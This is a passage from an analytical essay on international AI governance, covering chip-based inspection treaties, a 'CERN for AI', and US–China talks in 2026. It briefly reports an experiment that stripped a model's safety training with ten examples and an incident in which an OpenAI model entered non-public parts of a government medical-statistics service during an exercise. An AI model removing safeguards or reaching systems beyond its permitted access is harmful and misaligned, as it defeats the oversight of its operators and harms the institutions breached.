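The penalty in the AI version would be the loss of trade. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to sell those countries chips. After some time to prepare, each member might have to write these restrictions into its own law to stay certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual enforcement problem, in which every government hopes that others will punish a violator. Under this rule, a government that didn't take part would risk its own certificate, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. They might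 do that for an important trading partner by never withdrawing its certificate.

A country can also earn a certificate for good laws that it doesn't enforce. The Financial Action Task Force reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and rules, but that many were much less effective in practice. The import ban would face the same customs problem that led the ozone treaty's members to drop a similar ban, so restrictions on chips look more workable.

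The plan covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect the serious risks to appear there first because private companies lead the field. They also think military arms control will take longer. But a government could evade the rules by moving a training run to its army. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, with a smaller group starting first if necessary. The first AI summit took place in November 2023, but governments have not created such an organisation.

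### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft of November 2025, is much stricter. Its members would stop work towards superintelligence until they could build it safely, which the drafters think might take decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. A technical body would run the inspections. The two countries would have to agree on any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

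The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train one further. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members would also ban research on more efficient training methods and chips, which would otherwise soon make the threshold ineffective.

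Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and move them there. The drafters chose 16 because that many chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even on optimistic assumptions. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and would not normally sell any to outsiders. If inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, it would have to switch off its AI chips.

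A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could also order an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take what the draft calls "protective actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. It wouldn't need the council's permission, though the council would review the action. The other members, including the target, would promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate.

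Under the draft, a state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Finke wanted only four months' notice, so that members could leave before an outsider overtook them. The draft's terms would prevent a state from leaving in order to race, but they would also make joining more frightening, because a government could not easily take its chips back if it doubted that the agreement would last.

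| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Trager and colleagues' certifying body | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is limited** | Frontier training that breaks safety and security rules | Civilian AI that falls below minimum standards | Training above 10²⁴ operations, undeclared groups of chips and some research |
| **Who must join** | The few countries that make advanced chips; probably not China at first | Enough large markets for exclusion to hurt | The United States and China, then nearly everyone |
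| **Who inspects** | National regulators, and later the agency at the largest data centres | National regulators, whose work the body checks | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| **What follows a breach** | No more advanced chips | Loss of the certificate, then of trade in AI products and chips | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, and finally sabotage or force |
| **What members gain** | Chips, and a share in the benefits of AI | Access to markets, and help with monitoring | Assurance that rivals have stopped, and continued use of chips and existing models |

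### A suspicious warehouse

Suppose a member state appears to have 20,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse. Satellite pictures show new cooling equipment, and an employee says that a training run began two months ago. At the rate used earlier, the chips need nearly five months to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the run would reach that total in about 85 days.

Under Belfield's plan, the agency would look up the chips' last recorded owner and ask the national regulator for an explanation. If the regulator had missed the site, the regulator could stop the run and punish the company. If the government was protecting the project, the agency would declare the country non-compliant and exporters would stop selling it chips. That would hurt the country's next project, but the 20,000 chips in the warehouse would keep working. Belfield hopes that later chips will need regular coded permission to run,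 so that exporters could slow or stop a run like this one.

The certifying body would probably not go to the warehouse unless the state used its monitoring service. It would judge how the national regulator responded. A country whose regulator found the site and closed it might keep its certificate, even though a company had broken the rules. A country that covered up the run could lose its certificate, but if the process took as long as Israel's two years on the blacklist, the run would have finished long before. The government could also put the warehouse outside the scheme by saying it was military.

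The halt agreement has an advantage here because the warehouse would be in violation simply for holding more than 16 undeclared chips, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chips were doing. Inspectors could also get inside quickly, after about six days if the state used its full five days to explain and the council then ordered an inspection. But in that time the chips could complete about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the banned amount.

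All three plans become much weaker if the warehouse is in China or the United States. China would probably be outside Belfield's agency, and the United States designs most of the chips that the agency would withhold. Members of the certifying body would have to restrict trade with one of the world's two largest economies. Under the draft agreement, an inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the suspected country could block it. The drafters took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it.

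The draft relies instead on each power's own intelligence services and its right to act alone. A nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival bomb its data centres just because it once promised not to retaliate. The more credible penalty, as in a repeated game, is that the other side stops keeping the agreement. An agency couldn't punish either of the two leading powers by itself, so for them it would mainly be useful for discovering a violation early and convincing others that it had happened.

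### Capture, rigidity and exclusion

The strongest members might use an agency for their own purposes, and the draft agreement comes close to guaranteeing it. Its Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body, sets the budget, and can amend the agreement for all members. India could join under one set of rules, and the United States and China could later change them without its vote.

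Defenders can answer that the two powers won't accept limits they don't control, and that their rivalry would keep each from misusing the agency. Rivalry should stop either power from turning the agency against the other, but not stop them from jointly turning it against third countries, as the superpowers partly did with the NPT. Trager and colleagues would put states with and without frontier AI on the governing board, together with technical experts and civil society groups. The ozone fund's rule, which requires separate majorities of richer and poorer countries, would protect the weaker members more than seats alone. I think capture is a serious objection to the draft's voting rules, but not to every possible agency.

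Rigidity is a bigger problem for AI than for most technologies because a threshold can become outdated within a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it, based on how well new models perform on a broad set of tests. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations matched an older one that had needed 10²⁶, the panel could lower the threshold fivefold. They point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its compute threshold without full approval from Parliament. The draft agreement would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

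These rules address the complaint that treaties are too slow, but a government that ratifies a flexible treaty doesn't know what it may have to give up later. EU members accept this uncertainty from the Commission because they share courts and a parliament. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto, which the draft gives them, and either could use it to keep an outdated threshold in place.

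Some dangers would also escape a compute threshold, no matter how often experts revised it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. An agency that dealt only with large training runs would not detect this. That is a good reason to give the agency a narrow job and leave such misuse to other bodies.

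Poorer states have a different complaint. Restrictions on chips and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, would make it harder for them to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. A cap on frontier training would affect them less, because most countries lack the computing power to break it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Gomes argues that restrictions without an alternative push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised use. In one case, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

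Gomes nevertheless wants a multilateral body with some of the IAEA's functions to supervise safeguards built into chips, so that open models can circulate more safely. The disagreement is therefore over the terms of membership. Trager and colleagues would have their organisation monitor companies on behalf of states that lack regulators of their own, so joining would require little of them. Belfield would offer training and computing power. These offers are still vague, whereas countries that joined the ozone treaty in return for money knew much better what they would get. The sums are also small. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, about a tenth of what the ozone fund had received by 2023.

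### One agency or several

The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the world is more likely to get a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. Climate policy works like this, with treaties, scientific panels, development banks and groups of large economies. The paper gives three reasons why this would suit AI. Different institutions could work on different problems at once. Each could choose its own members, so a dispute between the United States and China over military AI need not delay a scientific panel. Governments could also begin with voluntary rules instead of waiting for a treaty that might never be agreed.

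Events since 2024 mostly support that forecast. The UN has created a panel and a dialogue, national institutes test models together, and the World Internet Conference reports that China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Carnegie paper also acknowledges that overlapping bodies can leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and that governments can choose whichever body suits them or set up a rival one. For example, a government accused of a secret training run might present a report clearing it from a friendlier institution.

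Supporters of an agency can accept the forecast and still want one. Nuclear governance is itself a regime complex, in which the IAEA inspects, the NPT sets the obligations, a group of suppliers restricts exports and the Security Council decides on punishment. Belfield's plan similarly separates inspection from chip restrictions. So the existence of many AI institutions is compatible with having one inspectorate among them, but it is a reason not to expect that inspectorate to do everything.

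Several bodies could probably set standards, provide benefits and handle incident reports without much harm, but inspection is harder to divide. Suppose two groups of countries each keep their own chip register. A dealer in the first group sells 5,000 chips to a buyer in the second, and the first register correctly records that they have left. If the buyer never reports them, inspectors in the second group see no gap to investigate, and neither register lists the chips. The two inspectorates could compare their records of every sale, but they would then be sharing most of the information that a single agency would hold.

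## Proposals for a joint international AI laboratory

Some people want governments to do part or all of the work of building AI together, in a joint laboratory they usually call a "CERN for AI". They prefer this to an inspectorate, which would check how companies and countries build AI but leave them competing.

### What CERN is and why it worked

CERN is a particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland. After the Second World War, Niels Bohr and other physicists lobbied European governments for a joint laboratory, and 12 countries founded it in 1954. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, smashes particles together in a 27-kilometre ring. According to a Chatham House essay, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building the collider.

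CERN's founding treaty limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", a phrase that Wright quotes in a 2023 course project on AI versions of CERN. The treaty also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and no member has to pay more than a quarter of the total. Each member has one vote, however much it pays, and a simple majority settles most questions.

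Sharing particle accelerators made sense partly because they were so expensive. The United States tried to build a bigger collider alone in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion. The United States later put $531 million into CERN's collider. CERN's members also had little reason to hide what they learned. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, for example, gave no country an advantage over another. CERN even put the software for its most valuable invention, the World Wide Web, in the public domain in 1993.

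### Three projects with the same name

Wright complained that proposals for a "CERN for AI" often leave unclear whether the aim is to make AI safer or more capable. People use the name for at least three projects, only one of which would limit AI.

#### A European laboratory

The best-funded proposal is a laboratory to help Europe catch up with the United States and China. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed design. It estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or roughly eight times CERN's budget per year. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the laboratory would also license its technology and rent out computing power.

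The laboratory would have two tracks. In one, programme directors would have wide freedom to fund teams at universities and companies, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency that Petropoulos and colleagues take as a model. In the other, in-house teams would do work that needs tighter security or closer collaboration. A board of member countries would have final control. Two expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The first members would be the EU and its close neighbours, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

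Europe has begun to build a similar but much smaller laboratory. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes EFAI as a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. It should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. This initial funding is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for.

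The proposed funding may not be enough to reach the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. Petropoulos and colleagues answer this kind of pessimism by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively few resources. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed little compute also supports their case, though a company spends compute on many experiments besides the final training run.

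The European Commission has put the CERN label on data centres too. EUbusiness reported that in February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories" "akin to a CERN for AI". By July 2026 this had become a €30 billion call for up to seven sites, but Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. The tender is for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), whereas CERN does pure science with public funding. The EU also runs RAISE, a virtual institute for using AI in science, with €107 million of public money (CADE, *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*).

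The design from Petropoulos and colleagues doesn't require anyone to limit or slow AI development. A successful European laboratory would add a competitor at the frontier, and the governments that owned it would have something to lose from a cap. It might still give Europe more influence over a treaty, since Petropoulos and colleagues argue that Europe can't do much to shape an industry located almost entirely elsewhere.

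#### A shared safety research centre

Another version would study AI models without competing to build the most capable ones. Chatham House describes a centre with its own computers and privileged access to companies' models and training data. Its researchers could compare the safety of different companies' systems and publish tests and auditing tools that no single company has much reason to pay for.

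The centre would depend on the companies it studied. They might withhold information, or refuse to let outsiders copy a model for fear of theft. Chatham House also warns that safety researchers who moved to the centre would no longer be close to the most advanced work, where they might learn more and notice problems sooner. Governments could require companies to cooperate, but then the centre would begin to resemble an inspectorate.

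Governments have so far paid for modest versions of a joint laboratory. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for safety research, with its Canadian counterpart and several companies. The fund gives grants to scattered researchers instead of bringing them together.

#### An exclusive project

The third version would restrict the most advanced work to one place. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "island" in a 2023 essay for the Financial Times. Researchers would try to build what Hogarth called God-like AI inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Attempting this anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell the resulting systems only after researchers had proved them safe.

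Later that year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar body, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, while companies could still build narrower systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis explicitly did not address whether a moratorium was politically feasible, which is the main question for an optimist about institutions.

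| Kind of laboratory | What it would do | Would it limit AI? | Government support by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European laboratory | Build models that compete with American and Chinese ones | No | EFAI, with more than €1 billion in public and private backing |
| Shared safety centre | Test and study models that companies build | Not by itself, though its tests could help to enforce a limit | Joint tests and small grant programmes |
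| Exclusive project | Carry out all of the most advanced work | Yes, because everyone else would have to stop | None |

### The case for doing the work in one place

An exclusive project appeals mainly because it would remove the race. Companies that are a few months apart can't easily delay a model to fix a safety problem, because a rival may not wait. A single laboratory with no close competitor could take the time it needed. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage adds that a large enough lead would protect against reckless latecomers, since they couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety entirely.

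One laboratory should also be easier to monitor than many. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that inspectors enforcing a cap have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training. Under a monopoly, they would only have to make sure nobody else had the means to do such training. This was also the reasoning behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, on which the United States based the Baruch Plan.

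Inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training models on the chips that run finished models for customers, unless the laboratory took over those chips too. A rule against all advanced training outside the laboratory is simpler to apply than a cap, but inspectors would have to check just as many buildings.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that a big enough head start might make much of this checking unnecessary. If the United States and the EU pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that even other great powers would give up. The argument depends on whether danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a certain level of capability. A country whose model is two years behind the best might have no hope of dominating the world, but the model could still help someone make a biological weapon. Emery‑Xu and colleagues accept that a head start would not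 be enough in that case and some form of global verification would be needed.

### Non-proliferation, inspection or monopoly

Emery‑Xu and colleagues compare an international monopoly with two other ways of governing military uses of AI.

The first is non-proliferation modelled on the NPT, with agreed norms for how the few powers that keep advanced AI may use it. These powers wouldn't need to inspect one another closely, and cheating would be less tempting because one more country with the technology changes the balance of power less than the first country to get it does. But this works only if the powers eventually stop taking risks to get ahead. The nuclear powers largely did, because once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, extra warheads added little. If each advance in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, the powers that have it will keep racing.

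Verified limits on everyone would address that race, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties going back to 1868 and find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When the powers gave up biological weapons, for instance, they already had nuclear ones. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also fear that a cap would hold many competitors close together just short of a breakthrough, making it more likely that one would cheat.

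The claim that great powers have never accepted invasive monitoring is overstated. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. However, both countries kept other missiles that could reach the same targets, so the point about substitutes still holds.

A monopoly would end the competition and require less intrusive checks than a cap, but governments would have to entrust part of their security to an international body. The only clear precedent for such a monopoly is the plan that failed in 1946. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think AI might suit a monopoly better than nuclear technology did, because the rising cost of competing may by itself concentrate the industry in a few hands.

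In their abstract, they write that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible. In their conclusion, they lean towards non-proliferation, which they call the most feasible multilateral option because it has the best precedent and preserves the leading powers' position. They add that nobody can yet know which would be most effective. This is little help to an optimist who wants to limit the United States and China, since non-proliferation seems feasible mainly because it would require so little of them.

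### Where AI differs from particle physics

CERN can publish everything because its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value. A frontier model is valuable partly because competitors don't have it, and publishing the method would help every rival project. An AI laboratory could still publish its safety research and let members use its models over the internet without giving them copies. Members would then have use of the models without learning how to build them, and would have to trust the laboratory not to cut them off.

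CERN's founders also had no private industry to displace. AI companies already employ most of the leading researchers and own most of the chips, so an exclusive laboratory would have to absorb the companies or ban their most advanced work. The United States would bear most of that loss and might ask for control in return. CERN's rules give each member state one vote, so under them the United States would have the same vote as Luxembourg. It has never joined CERN as a full member, and it seems unlikely to accept those terms for a technology it leads.

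A single laboratory would concentrate power. Whoever captured it, whether a government, a group of governments or its own staff, would control the most capable AI in the world. Emery‑Xu and colleagues discuss two safeguards. Each major power could hold a digital key, so that no training run could start without all of them. Governments could also put the laboratory somewhere hard to defend, so that any major power could destroy it if another took it over. Keys look more practical, but they would give each power a veto, and Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the joint one down. Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen members of the public, who would have no project of their own to protect. Governments might well refuse to give ordinary people that much say over their security.

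Theft is a related danger, because a successful spy would get the world's best work at once. But governments could concentrate all their security effort on one organisation. Brundage wants them to do this before they pool any capabilities research, and to reach the highest of the five levels in a RAND scheme for securing model weights. He says today's data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure.

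Members might also run secret programmes, and their scientists would bring home what they learned at the laboratory. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a member that secretly had a twentieth of the laboratory's compute and learned of every new algorithm immediately would be about 20 months behind. The laboratory could therefore pause for safety for at most about 20 months. If it kept its algorithms secret for a year, its lead would grow to about 32 months.

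Brundage therefore suggests trying a system in which each team knows only part of the method. This would also limit the damage from any one spy or defector. But it is nearly the opposite of how CERN works, and Brundage admits it might make the project too secretive for outsiders to trust.

### Starting from existing companies

Brundage's plan aims to get the benefits of a single project without creating one from scratch. It starts with companies because they already have the researchers and equipment, and because AI, unlike the atomic bomb, began largely in the private sector. He hopes that this civilian start will lead to a better outcome than nuclear weapons did.

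Companies and countries would first work together on secure chips and data centres. They would then pool safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine their work on capabilities only after that, and finally they would distribute the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the most capable system.

The partners could commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Promises could also take effect only once enough others had joined, as the ozone treaty did. Small steps suit a repeated game because nobody loses much if a partner drops out early. The danger comes later, when a company has to give up so much compute that it could no longer compete alone.

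Companies might agree in order to avoid the risk of harsh regulation or nationalisation, and because governments would share the cost of security. They would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from cooperating so closely. Brundage proposes that the United States lead, with early help from its intelligence allies and from chip-industry countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks China's membership can't be delayed too long, but he doesn't have a full answer to the distrust between the two countries, and he calls military AI one of the parts of the proposal he is least sure about.

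The plan wouldn't limit AI development in its early stages, and Brundage expects progress to speed up once companies combine their capabilities research. The limit would come later, from the agreed level of risk. If safety research fell behind, the project could slow down for as long as its lead over outsiders allowed, but the plan doesn't guarantee that it would.

### Laboratory or inspectorate first

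Some campaigners for an AI treaty think the CERN idea is a distraction. They argue that governments will pay for a laboratory to catch up with the leaders, but that this does little for safety. An exclusive project would require a pause and the merger of rival companies, which they argue governments won't accept. In their view, the world lacks political will and enforcement more than research. They would start by agreeing on red lines that no AI developer may cross, and then set up an inspectorate to check compliance.

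Spending so far supports their first point. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reports that the EU's latest plan aims to avoid losing more ground to the United States and China. Their historical argument, that past regimes agreed on rules before building institutions, is weaker. It roughly fits the ozone treaty, but the IAEA was founded 11 years before the NPT was signed.

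It isn't clear that a joint laboratory and an inspectorate compete for the same money. Europe is paying for its laboratory as industrial policy, so if it cancelled the project, the money would more likely go to other industrial projects than to inspectors. The two may compete more for ministers' attention. A shared safety centre is the easiest kind of joint laboratory to combine with an inspectorate, because it could develop tests for the inspectors.

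An exclusive laboratory would need inspectors from the start, unless it was so far ahead that nobody could catch up, because without them no member could be confident that the others had stopped their own work. An inspectorate can operate without a joint laboratory, so it makes sense to build the inspectorate first. But the preparations overlap, since Brundage's first stage includes tamper-resistant chips with unique IDs and location trackers, which the inspectors would also need.

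## Whether the leading powers would agree, and in time

No agency or laboratory could limit frontier AI unless the United States and China accepted it. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and their governments now discuss AI directly. By early December they had not announced any limit that would slow AI development in either country. Downs and his co-authors judged treaties by how much they change what states would otherwise have done, and the same test works for the smaller promises governments have made so far.

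### What governments have promised

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence on AI's risks and benefits but does not tell governments what to do. Governments use the Dialogue to compare policies. Both cover only civilian AI, and governments are not obliged to consider the panel's report or attend the Dialogue. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members.

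Chatham House argues that the UN generally can't override a state's wishes on technology, and that its search for consensus tends to produce the weakest text that everyone will sign. The panel could still give rivals a shared set of facts, as the ozone panels did, though those panels reported to governments that already had limits they could adjust.

The United States and China have gone further with each other. They agreed to official talks on AI after the May summit, and the first took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match.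 The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing kept the word AI and promised it "in November 2026".

Both governments have committed to talks and a channel, but they have not said when they must use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require its use. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the same gap, and that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

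Those details could decide whether the channel helps. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. American officials might treat this as the company's problem and report nothing, while Chinese officials who heard about it from the hospital might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned about this kind of misreading in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI has disclosed a similar incident, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for medical statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026.

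Some people close to the Chinese side want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, set out possible topics for the November talks. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't comply. A channel with these rules would oblige governments to report incidents.

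It is unclear whether the November round took place, let alone what it produced. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. A week later, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the round as due that month. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may regard the meeting as the exchange they had promised.

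The most substantial result from Shenzhen concerns military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement's scope as both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The broader version would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile without waiting for an operator, while the narrower one would allow that and much else.

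Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. The understanding therefore rests on an American official's description of a conversation. Neither side can easily check whether the other is complying, and compliance would probably require little change from armies whose generals already want to stay in charge.

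Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will promote it in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so any text it adopted would have both powers' consent, but either could weaken the text first, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. For now the compact commits nobody to anything, including Britain, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a national AI law.

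### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump has opposed limits more openly than Xi has. On the day of their September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) attributes Trump's reluctance to his wish to preserve American leadership.

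Trump's position shifted slightly in November. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. Minimum guardrails could mean a duty to test models for dangerous abilities, or only the tests that companies already run.

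Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the rules as a new source of friction despite the warm summit. Bessent said on his return that American companies needed to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this has a reason to refuse an equal cap on training, which would let China catch up.

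Chinese officials sound keener on international rules. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive circles when reporters asked about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries (Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026)). Under plans like Belfield's, an agency would probably begin with American allies. Beijing might see it as another exclusive circle and be harder to recruit later.

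None of these Chinese statements mentions foreign inspectors. Chatham House argues that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If so, some inspections are impossible, but inspectors could still count chips without seeing a model. A common standard for testing models looks even easier to agree on. China already requires companies to register and test many of their models. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover tests before release, and Abiri's commentary argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

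Much of the recent goodwill depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That should worry institutionalists, who claim that agreements can outlast the leaders who make them, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the votes in the US Senate. Trump could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily. Beijing has seen this happen with the Iran deal, which President Obama joined without Senate ratification and Trump later left.

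Other governments are not pushing the two powers very hard. According to Chatham House, the EU has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, and middle powers worry more about getting access to advanced AI than about restraining it.

### What the companies have asked for

AI companies have commercial reasons to resist limits, and for years that made them an obvious obstacle. Many of their employees now want governments to be able to impose limits. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies (more than 1,300 by IFP's count) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

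The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to endorse than slowing down. Still, the statement may have changed what the companies expect of each other. Its signatories say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This is useful if the race between companies is a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if it expected the others to. It doesn't help much with China, because the 20 signatories featured on the website all work for American organisations.

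In his September plan, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support, presumably because of antitrust law.

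The plan is harder to extend to China. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. Preserving that lead makes pacing more attractive to American politicians but probably less attractive to Chinese ones. Salib expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second.

Even if both governments wanted a limit, they would depend on the companies to carry it out. Chatham House sees this dependence as a main reason for the present deadlock. It cites estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, less than the biggest AI companies spend in a week. Regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to tell them, so a government could sign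 a cap on training without knowing whether its own companies were complying. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help if they could also report to governments.

Governments may still be able to control AI companies despite these sums. Washington imposed its new chip rules even though they cost Nvidia business. Companies have more influence earlier, when governments are deciding what they want. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for the most general AI models because they feared losing competitiveness. Company leaders might weaken that fear if they keep asking for limits, but they might also stop asking when a rival gets ahead.

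### Four forecasts

People who have studied the same diplomacy expect very different things from it.

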